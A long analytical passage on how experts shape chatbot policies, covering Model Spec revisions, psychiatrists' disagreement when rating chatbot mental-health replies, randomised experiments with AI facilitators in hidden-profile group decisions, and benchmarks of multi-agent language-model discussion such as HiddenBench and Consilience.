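Feng and colleagues used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, which Anthropic replaced in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. That may suit knowledge like the OCD specialist's, which is mostly an explanation. A model taught why repeated reassurance can do harm might recognise the same problem in a man who keeps asking whether he locked his door.

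OpenAI has revised its Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 update extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". All eight groups had looked for disclaimers in the model's replies, so some of their rules about limits might no longer count as novel.

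OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the document around five values. The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Half of the PolicyPad sessions were about conversational tone, so some of the experts' rules may no longer have an obvious place in the Spec. Others might now count as novel only because OpenAI removed similar ones.

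One of the five values, care, includes following relevant professional norms. A strict annotator could say that this already covers asking about jurisdiction or explaining confidentiality, while a lenient one could count both as new because the Spec doesn't mention them. Whether a rule counts as new therefore depends partly on how general the published policy is. The new Spec also has a subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations and memories, to understand what people want. A model would need this context to detect that the frightened man has asked the same question all week, but it would still have to recognize why that matters.

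Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the revised spec similar to the old one in philosophy and effect. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Experts who extend conversations in PolicyPad could supply harder examples. Even if the spec has no room for a detailed rule on reassurance, OpenAI could use the specialist's five-message conversation as an example or a test.

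### PolicyCraft and Policy Projector

PolicyCraft, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, starts with votes on individual cases. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) had students in two university courses design rules on using generative AI for coursework. The students discussed whether each use should be allowed, whatever the current rules said, and then proposed or revised rules to match. This helped them see whether they disagreed about the case or only about a rule's wording. PolicyCraft led to rules with stronger support and more consensus than a system that gave no help in using cases. The courses adopted the rules after some refinement.

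Consensus matters for course rules because the students have to follow them. It is a poor measure of whether a panel has heard from its OCD specialist, since the other two clinicians might agree more easily without her exception. But voting on cases could still help her. If she submits the conversation in which the man asks five times, her colleagues have to judge that specific reply, and a split vote would show them there is something to discuss.

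Policy Projector lets a policy designer review a large collection of model replies on a map, group them under concepts such as "violence", and write if-then rules (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024). For example, a rule might require the model to rewrite a reply without graphic details if it contains both violence and such details. *Policy Maps*, the paper describing the tool, reports that in an evaluation with 12 AI safety experts it helped designers write rules about problems such as incorrect gender assumptions and immediate threats to physical safety.

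Unlike PolicyPad, Policy Projector was not built for groups, but the two could complement each other. PolicyPad's sessions started with five scenarios per task, which can easily miss a rare problem. Given a large collection of real conversations, the OCD specialist could use Policy Projector to define a concept such as "asks again after reassurance" and see how many conversations match it. This would give her colleagues an estimate of how common the problem is, which neither her clinical experience nor a single scenario can provide.

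## Three psychiatrists grading alone: what separate judgments show and averages hide

In the PolicyPad sessions, experts could watch each other type, and they rarely challenged one another. Jafari and colleagues instead had three psychiatrists each score the same 360 chatbot replies alone, so nobody could soften a harsh judgment out of politeness or drop it because the group had moved on.

GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and compulsions. Some messages stated the problem bluntly and others only hinted at it. The psychiatrists graded the replies without knowing which model had written each one. They used a shared rubric with eight factors, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best): severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical advice, and clarity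 about the limits of an AI. Before grading, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other replies.

### How far apart the scores were

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 for clarity about the AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Some of these low values are less alarming than they sound, because when most replies are similar, even small differences between raters lower the correlation. All three psychiatrists, for example, gave average harm scores of about 4 or higher.

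Psychiatrist A averaged 3.82 on the factor covering the AI's limits and psychiatrist C averaged 2.13, a difference of 1.69 points. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

This factor also had a Krippendorff's alpha of -0.203. Alpha compares the disagreement between scores for the same reply with the disagreement between scores paired at random, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One consistently strict rater can be enough to push alpha below zero, so the negative value doesn't have to mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If one rater gives every reply a 2, another a 3 and the third a 4, two scores for the same reply never match, but two scores drawn at random from all the replies match about a third of the time. Alpha is then about -0.5, although no rater has ranked the replies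 in the opposite order to another.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about dangerous subjects. For replies about suicidal thoughts, a score was on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three, and for self-harm 0.57, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. (Scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67, and scores of 3, 4 and 4 would give 0.44.) The figure for hallucinations was slightly higher than for suicidal thoughts, though the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The figure for OCD was among the lowest, at 0.48. But the psychiatrists saw only single replies, so they never judged a model that was reassuring the same person repeatedly.

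### One reply, three outlooks

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. A first asked, "could this hurt someone?" B wanted to know whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about replies so cold that people close the chat. C cared most about culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for limits only if the model explicitly reminded users that it was an AI, not a professional.

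One of the study's invented users is drinking more, his hangovers affect his work, and his wife wants him to cut back. Suppose a model politely tells him to drink less and see a doctor. Psychiatrist A might give this reply a 4 overall because it is harmless and points him to professional help. B might give it a 3 because it is too generic to persuade him. C might give it a 2 because it assumes that he has a doctor and could admit to drinking without shame, and because the model never mentions that it is an AI. Their scores would differ even though none of them had misread the reply or missed a fact about alcohol.

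The actual scores fit these outlooks less neatly than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They take C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) to mean that C saw the most danger. But in their rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently judged the replies safer than A or B did. It is hard to believe that C used the scale backwards, because C would then have rated nearly every reply as potentially deadly or close to it. B, who put engagement first, gave the lowest harm scores (about 3.95), even though A was the one who put safety first.

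### What an average hides

Suppose a model tells a heavy drinker to stop drinking completely tonight, and three psychiatrists score the severity of potential harm as 1, 3 and 5. The one who gives it a 1 knows that sudden withdrawal can cause fatal seizures in severely dependent drinkers. The average is 3, which in the rubric means reversible or limited harm. Three psychiatrists who all gave a 3 would produce the same average, so a developer who sees only that number can't tell the two cases apart or learn about the risk of seizures.

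More raters would make the average steadier, but it would still hide one psychiatrist's warning. With a single-rater correlation r, the reliability of an average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Across all factors r was 0.269, which gives 0.52 for three psychiatrists and 0.77 for nine, if the other six differ in the same way. By the usual convention, 0.77 is excellent. But if one of the nine rates the advice to stop drinking 1 and the other eight rate it 4, the average is 3.7, and the danger is even harder to see.

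A majority vote discards the dissenting score altogether. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. They split two to one on 113 of the 450 ratings, and the researchers used the majority's answer as the reference. In the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm".

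Lone objections are often right, at least about facts. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked annotators, who were medical professionals, students and AI researchers, to look for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. When several annotators checked the same passage, they all flagged an error in only six cases, so nearly every flag was disputed. But medical experts who reviewed the disputed passages upheld 87% of individual flags, and separate fact-checkers upheld 75%. Any one annotator found only about a fifth of the errors. The experts had read the annotators' comments, which may have swayed them. Also, an annotator who missed an error may have overlooked it rather than lacked the knowledge to see it.

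If a developer treats every low score as an alarm, adding raters produces more false alarms. If each rater independently objects to 5% of safe replies, 14% of those replies will draw an objection from at least one of three raters, and 37% from at least one of nine. It is more practical to ask for a written reason with each low score and check it, because the OCD specialist's 2 is of little use to a developer who doesn't know why she gave it.

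### How often other clinicians agree

The psychiatrists gave identical scores in only 32% to 38% of comparisons. Most other published rates are higher. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time on whether replies met specific criteria, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

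Companies and universities outside the large AI laboratories have also published rates. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial of that test, before the validation by Bentley and colleagues. For *K-Bench* (2026), Vowels, Vowels and colleagues had six clinicians and trainees rate longer simulated conversations about several kinds of risk.

| Source | What clinicians judged | How often two clinicians agreed |
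|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight factors, five-point scale | 32–38% |
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | Safety around suicide risk, early rubric | 43% |
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety around suicide risk, revised rubric | 83% (calculated from their counts) |
| OpenAI, mental health | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% |
| OpenAI, HealthBench | Criterion met or not | 55–75% |
| Vowels and colleagues | Rubric items on several risks | 89% |

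These rates are not directly comparable, because people match by luck more often when they have fewer options or when one answer is very common. In the HealthBench data, physicians decided that a reply met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians who said "met" at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, which is only about a third of the way from 65% to perfect agreement.

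The clinicians in K-Bench also had difficulty with suicide. They agreed on the severity of a simulated user's suicide risk 66% of the time, compared with 84% for self-harm. Experts outside psychiatry disagree too. Two physicians who graded replies for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had a kappa of 0.51. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists agreed on 34 of 50 cases, possibly because one applied the definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice.

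### Was the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because of their clinical philosophies, and that more calibration would not have resolved the disagreement. This is fairly convincing for the factor on the AI's limits, because C described a clear standard and applied it to almost every reply, which random error can't explain.

It is less convincing for the other factors. There was only one psychiatrist per outlook, so the study can't separate an outlook from one person's scoring habits. The interviews came after the scoring and included questions about why ratings differed, which may have encouraged the psychiatrists to find a principle behind what had been a quick impression. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given a different score a month later.

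Raters may also disagree because they lack details about the patient. B pointed out that raters have to picture who is receiving the reply, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was also 13% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a developer can easily add a user's age, history and access to care to a test scenario. The finished model often won't have those details, so the experts can also discuss what it should ask.

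The rubric also caused some of the disagreement. A 2 for limits meant the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C based the grade on the missing disclaimer, while A based it on the referral. They would probably have given the same answers to two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the referral. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.82 for questions of this kind, with the highest for whether a reply named a specific source of help.

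In VERA-MH, agreement rose from 43% to 83% after the developers revised the rubric, trained the clinicians more thoroughly and gave them feedback along the way. They had attributed the early rate to limited training and unclear differences between the options. The conversations had also changed, so the rubric and training may not explain the whole increase.

But a rubric can also produce agreement by settling the disputed question in advance. The revised VERA-MH rubric classes a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". A and C could both apply that rule correctly while C still thought it too lenient, and their scores would not show the disagreement.

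### Missing facts and conflicting values

If the psychiatrists disagree about the heavy drinker because only one of them knows about seizures, she can tell the others, who can look it up and change their scores. Similarly, Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each passage first and then read comments from the annotators and a language model. In about a third of the cases where an expert had initially seen no error, the comments changed the expert's mind. That is encouraging for anyone who knows something the others don't, although a persuasive comment that is wrong could have the same effect.

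Telling A about C's standard for disclaimers would not have this effect, because A already thinks a referral is enough. Part of their dispute is factual, since an experiment could test whether reminders lead more people to seek help or just drive them away. But suppose the experiment found that reminders stop some users from mistaking the model for a therapist and drive away others who have nobody else to talk to. A and C could accept that result and still disagree about which harm matters more.

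Somebody at the developer has to make that choice, and if they average the scores, they make it without anyone noticing. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their outlook before they rate anything, and that developers keep the ratings separate by outlook. A developer could also ask each expert what evidence would change their score. The panel can check any finding an expert names, but an expert who says that no finding would matter is probably defending a value, and the developer should record it as one. The clinicians in OpenAI's 2024 workshops resolved their disagreements quickly, but without separate scores from before the discussion, nobody can tell whether they had disagreed about evidence or values.

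## Human and AI facilitators: two randomised experiments

Panel members' separate scores show where they disagree, but members usually have to meet to learn why, and someone has to run the meeting. A good facilitator might ask the OCD specialist what she thinks before the panel moves on. Two recent experiments tested whether a language model can facilitate small groups facing a hidden profile. In one, the AI facilitator brought out more facts but didn't improve decisions. In the other, decisions improved a lot.

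### Choosing a host city

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 online groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a large sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With good points counted as 1, bad points as −1 and neutral ones as 0, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member's sheet listed only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, and Myloria scored highest on every sheet. Five of Eldoron's seven good points each appeared on only one sheet.

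Groups had ten minutes to discuss the cities by text chat. Some had no help, and some saw a single reminder at the start that people might have different information and should share it. Others had a human facilitator, who was simply a sixth online participant, or an AI facilitator, GPT-4o. The AI posted a message about every 90 seconds and replied when anyone addressed it. Both facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons, but neither had any facts about the cities.

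| | No help | One reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI's 2.9 extra facts were the only clear increase over no help. Groups with the AI shared more facts without sending more messages. The AI seems to have done this mainly by calling on quiet people. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, 23% of whom never named anyone. Among groups in which everybody contributed, the quietest member added about as many facts with the AI as without it, so the gain probably came from people who would otherwise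 have added nothing.

Calling on a quiet member helps only if that person knows something the others don't. Two of the five sheets contained no unshared facts, and the AI could not tell which. A panel's facilitator can better judge whom to call on, because she can find out in advance that, for example, one member treats OCD.

The fall from 31% to 23% in correct choices could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, so a large benefit looks unlikely.

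Groups mostly went wrong after their members had mentioned the facts. Alsobay and colleagues quote the title of a 1996 paper by Alan Dennis, "You can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think". Among groups with an AI facilitator, 63% mentioned enough facts in the chat to put Eldoron first, but only 23% chose it. At least 40% therefore had the facts they needed and still picked another city.

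Members could see their sheets throughout, so forgetting can't explain this. But the city groups had to decide for themselves whether friendly residents outweigh humid weather, whereas Lightle's students knew exactly how much each fact was worth.

They also seem to have given more weight to facts in Myloria's favour. Alsobay and colleagues estimated how a group's choice varied with the scores of the facts it had mentioned, and found that a point for Myloria mattered almost twice as much as a point for Eldoron. On these estimates, if the facts in the chat gave Myloria a score of 3, as every member's sheet did, Eldoron would need about 5.6, close to its full score of 6, to have an even chance of being chosen. We would expect this if people discount facts that contradict their first opinion, but it is only a correlation. Groups that already leaned towards Myloria may have brought up more of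 its good points.

Participants thought the AI was better than the human at drawing out information and summarising it, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators, and one participant felt "a bit pressured" when it called on them. The four sets of groups felt about equally successful, even though most groups had chosen the wrong city. So a developer that asks its experts afterwards whether a workshop went well will learn little about what the workshop missed.

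### Choosing a professor

In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, 46 groups of three had no facilitator and 92 had one based on GPT-5. The facilitator wrote to each member privately in half of those 92 groups and to the whole group in the other half.

The software checked the chat every ten seconds. If somebody had written something new, GPT-5 scored three possible messages from 0 to 100 for how much they would help:

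- a summary of what the group had said about each candidate
- a nudge to a member who had contributed little
- a devil's advocate message, which argued for another candidate when the group was agreeing too quickly

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message in under 75 words. If a participant posted in the meantime, the software dropped the message and started again with the updated conversation.

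| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Unanimous groups (calculated from published odds ratios) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

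The improvement in correct choices is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that members shared more of what only they knew is weaker. The increase in sharing was statistically significant only when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, and even those groups never mentioned more than 60% of the unshared facts about the best candidate.

A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a facilitator could raise the success rate just by helping people agree. Much of the gain seems to have come from this. Many more groups were unanimous with GPT-5, but unanimous groups were right about two-thirds of the time with or without it. If private messages had made groups unanimous more often without making unanimous groups more accurate, about 24 groups would have succeeded, and 26 did. Members of the facilitated groups also wrote about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice.

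The extra agreement may come from members being better informed. A lone holdout, for example, may have changed her vote because a summary showed her a fact she had missed. To check this, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group could see from their own sheet and everything in the chat that the best candidate was clearly ahead.

Each form of facilitation produced 11 more successes than no facilitation, but apparently in different ways. With messages to the group, seven of the 11 came from groups in which at least two members could see that the best candidate was ahead. With private messages, nine of the 11 came from groups in which at most one member could see this. The analysis was exploratory and the numbers are small, but it suggests that private messages helped groups choose the best candidate when most members lacked the facts to know why that candidate was best.

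That counts as a success in the experiment, but on a policy panel it might not last. If the OCD specialist's colleagues accept her exception without understanding it, they won't be able to defend it when someone later proposes merging it into the rule about warmth.

Participants also preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. Some who got private messages disliked that the AI had "different responses for every group member".

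The experiment can't show which kind of message helped, because every facilitated group could get all three. Nearly everyone saw a summary. Nudges reached 22% of participants in the private version and 59% in the public one, yet groups in both versions succeeded equally often, so nudges may not have been essential. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the software sent nudges when it detected a need for them.

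### Why the results may differ

The AI facilitator was associated with a drop of 9 percentage points in the city task and a gain of 24 in the hiring task. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the two results, but the experiments differ in many ways.

| | City task | Hiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them the best |
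| How to identify the best option | Members' own judgment | Most "exceptional" ratings |
| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus if all three chose correctly |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the best city as the group's choice | All three voted for the best candidate |
| AI facilitator | GPT-4o, at fixed intervals | GPT-5, when a message seemed useful |
| Devil's advocate messages | No | Yes |
| Did the AI know who had information on which topic? | No | Yes, though in private only for the member it was advising |

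Neither experiment tested any of these differences separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Other research makes some explanations more plausible than others.

Members' starting preferences could well explain the difference between the two experiments. Disagreement helped groups a great deal when Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked them to choose a pilot. In the city task, the facilitator had to persuade members to abandon a choice that all five sheets supported. In the hiring task, one member's facts already pointed to the right answer, and the other two had to listen to her.

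The explicit rule probably helped too, just as believing that the case could be solved helped groups in Stasser and Stewart's murder-mystery experiment, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*. A rule also makes summaries more useful. GPT-5 had instructions to list how many exceptional ratings had come up for each candidate, and the best candidate was by definition the one with the most. Once enough facts were in the chat, the summary nearly gave the answer. GPT-4o kept a list of pros and cons, but there was no rule for choosing a candidate from it.

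Groups also agreed less often in the hiring task. In about 90% of the city groups, all five members reported the same group decision, so a facilitator could gain little by helping them agree. Only half of the hiring groups without a facilitator voted unanimously. Success rates without a facilitator were almost identical (31% and 33%), but the city groups mostly failed by agreeing on the wrong option, while the hiring groups often failed to agree at all.

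There is less evidence about the remaining differences. GPT-5 had no access to any candidate's ratings, but in the public version it could identify, for example, which member had the information on mentorship and teaching. It could therefore direct a question to the right person, while GPT-4o could do so only by luck. Group size might also matter. According to earlier work cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups spend a larger share of their discussion on shared information without necessarily bringing out more of what only one member knows.

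No one has compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same task, so the better result may not be due to the newer model. Alsobay and colleagues have released their software and data, which would let another team run the city task with GPT-5 and the three kinds of message. If groups still chose Eldoron only about a quarter of the time, the task would be a more likely explanation than the model.

### Structured discussion, devil's advocates and group software

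Researchers tried most of these techniques long before language models could apply them. In 1989, Stasser, Taylor and Hanna told groups to collect all the facts before anyone stated a preference. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) report in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that this didn't reduce the bias towards shared information, and that later experiments with similar instructions were no more successful.

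That seems to conflict with Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's finding that groups solved hidden profiles far more often when they exchanged facts before preferences. But the experiments measured different things. Holding back preferences may help people judge the facts more fairly even if the group still talks mostly about facts everyone already knew, and a panel loses nothing by trying it.

General warnings have little effect. In a 1995 experiment reported by Greitemeyer and colleagues, telling members that their information differed did not change the bias, which fits the weak results of the reminder in the city task. Groups did better in a 1996 experiment when members knew where to look for unshared information. Toma and Butera's participants, who knew exactly which facts were theirs alone, mentioned most of them. "Please share everything you know" is therefore a much weaker prompt than "You're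 the only one here who treats OCD. Who could this rule harm?"

Training a group can also help. Larson and colleagues found in 1994 that groups trained in decision-making discussed more shared facts and more unshared facts than untrained groups did. Untrained groups began with shared facts and moved on to unshared ones, while trained groups kept about the same balance throughout. This would be useful to a panel with only ten minutes per rule.

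Greitemeyer and colleagues tested a more demanding procedure on 28 groups of three students in Munich. In half of the groups, each member argued for one of three options, such as flats or job applicants, and switched to another every three minutes. Switching gave members a chance to mention drawbacks of an option that only they knew about, which they would not have had if they had argued for the same option for the whole meeting, as Coffeng's board members did with their cards.

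Groups with rotating advocates mentioned 44% of their unshared facts over four cases, compared with 38% for groups in free discussion. They improved with practice, from 37% in the first case to 49% in the fourth, but their decisions were not measurably better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden profiles ended in the right choice, and no group found the best option unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. The experiment had 14 groups in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

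This was a particularly hard test because all three members began with the same wrong preference in 76% of the hidden-profile cases. Greitemeyer and colleagues contrast it with Winquist and Larson's task, in which members' own facts supported each option about equally and discussing more unshared information did improve decisions. The city task and the hiring task may differ in the same way.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) report a milder result in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues suspect that the benefit shrinks when the hidden profile is stronger.

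Using software as the devil's advocate might avoid some of the friction, because no member has to take on that awkward role. GPT-5's devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants in the private version and 76% in the public one. Facilitated groups rated their discussions about the same as other groups did, including for mutual respect. Genuine dissent is probably still more useful than a devil's advocate, human or AI, because a member who disagrees has her own reasons and will keep defending them.

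Earlier group software mostly gave people another way to communicate. Greitemeyer and colleagues count three experiments from 1996 in which discussion by computer largely failed to reduce the bias towards shared information, and one from 2000 with a better result. In *Group Decision Support* (Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff, 1991), 24 groups of five professionals and managers ranked solutions to a complex problem in computer conferences. Software that let groups elect a discussion leader increased consensus. This is an early sign that a tool can help people agree without necessarily giving them new information, although the task was not a hidden profile.

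None of this software could follow a conversation. In 1993, Phillips and Phillips wrote that a facilitator's key functions, such as observing and intervening, could not "of course, be carried out by computers". GPT-4o can now detect when a member has said nothing for five minutes and send her a question. But neither the old software nor GPT-4o has solved the problem of getting the other members to use her answer.

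### Facilitating a policy panel

A facilitator can reasonably expect to get more people talking and more facts into the discussion. This may help a policy panel more than it helped the city groups that still chose Myloria, because a policy panel can add a rule for each new risk. However, the figure of 2.9 extra facts counts both shared and unshared facts, so it doesn't show how many of them only one member had known.

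The facilitator should know each member's speciality beforehand and ask about it directly. Leadership style may also matter. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, found that groups discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, under leaders who invited participation than under directive ones. An AI facilitator can ask about specialities as well as a person can, but it should probably write shorter messages than GPT-4o did and avoid calling on people at fixed intervals.

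Summaries are riskier on a policy panel than in the hiring task, where GPT-5 had to keep track of one-word ratings, which are hard to distort. The OCD specialist's point is an explanation, and a 75-word summary of a discussion about six rules could easily lose it. She should check the summary before the panel relies on it.

A facilitator that makes agreement easier could do harm. In the hiring task, about two-thirds of unanimous groups were right, so more unanimity meant more correct choices, but a panel cannot assume that its unanimous decisions will usually be right. It would be safer for the facilitator to list points that nobody has answered and return to them before a vote. A panel often has only one draft rule and no rival to argue for, so a devil's advocate would also need a different job, such as describing a user whom the rule would harm.

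A language model acting as facilitator may be able to describe that user without the specialist's help. In a discussion of mental health, for example, it might bring up reassurance and OCD itself. Alsobay and colleagues call this a content intervention, as opposed to managing the process, and warn that it could bias a group or lead members to rely on the AI too much. It could also support a clinician who had hesitated to raise a problem her colleagues have never seen. The experiments did not test this kind of intervention, because they used invented cities and candidates that the models could know nothing about.

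Neither experiment included a trained human facilitator. The human facilitators in the city task were online participants with a page of instructions, so their poor results are little evidence of how professionals would do. Cost is a weak reason for a large AI developer to use software instead of a professional. Most of the 316 American facilitators whose fees Alsobay and colleagues looked up charged roughly $1,500 to $3,000 a day. At those rates, OpenAI could have hired one for all 19 of its 2024 workshops for $28,500 to $57,000, even if it paid for a full day each time.

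## Panels made of AI agents

Language models have already facilitated human groups and suggested rules to experts. A developer might also have several copies of a model, which researchers call agents, play the panel, either to replace the experts or to rehearse their meeting. To stand in for a panel, the agents would have to bring out what only one of them knows, which human groups find hard.

### HiddenBench

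*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that West City and East Town have shelter ready. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents' facts rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

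Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's facts.

Researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, agents chose the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its agents did together.

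People in groups of four also tried three of the tasks:

| Correct answers | Own facts only | After discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1% | 23% | 73% |

GPT-4.1 used a full set of facts better than people did but was worse at assembling one. The comparison is rough because only 24 human groups took part.

### Agents mostly fail to mention the facts

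According to Li and colleagues, the agents don't consider that others may know something they don't, so they settle early on whatever the shared facts suggest. Longer discussions didn't solve this. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20. Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by only one point in groups of seven, which had just five tasks. Telling agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%.

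Li and colleagues then changed the procedure itself on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24% | 71% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts for two rounds, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent states all its facts in its first message | 93% | 98% |

Both models scored much higher in plain discussion on the wider benchmark (about 32% and 55%), so the gains might be smaller there. Still, the last row shows that once the facts were shared, the agents nearly always used them correctly.

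People often don't act on information even after someone shares it, as the groups choosing a host city showed. A rehearsal with agents like these could therefore mislead a developer. A procedure might seem to work because it gets the OCD specialist's warning into the discussion, when the real difficulty is getting her colleagues to act on it.

Telling one agent to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. Developers can't assume that what helps one model will help another, let alone a group of clinicians.

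### Consilience: deciding who speaks next

In August 2026, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, described software that steers such a discussion. It has no facts of its own and doesn't answer the question. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent privately gives a probability for every possible answer.
2. The software measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion has become, and whether the last message repeated old facts or added a useful new one. It also looks for premature agreement, which means that the average probability of one answer is above 70% early on although the last message added little evidence.
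3. A controller chooses one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, ask for a new fact, or ask a quiet agent for its facts.
4. The software chooses the speaker. For the first two moves, it picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. For the other two, it picks the agent that has spoken least.
5. Before going ahead, the software checks the controller's choice by trying all the available moves on separate copies of the discussion. It scores each result, with lower scores for less uncertainty, disagreement and repetition and for more new evidence. If the controller's move scores too far behind the best one, the software uses the best one instead.
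6. The discussion ends at a fixed limit or when a stopping rule applies, and the agents vote. In some versions, the controller can call the vote early.

Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions to set the threshold for "too far behind" in step 5. Under certain assumptions, the controller's own choice in any given round has at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, of falling within that threshold. This guarantee applies to the software's score for the next move, not to the final answer, and a group that is confidently wrong could still score well.

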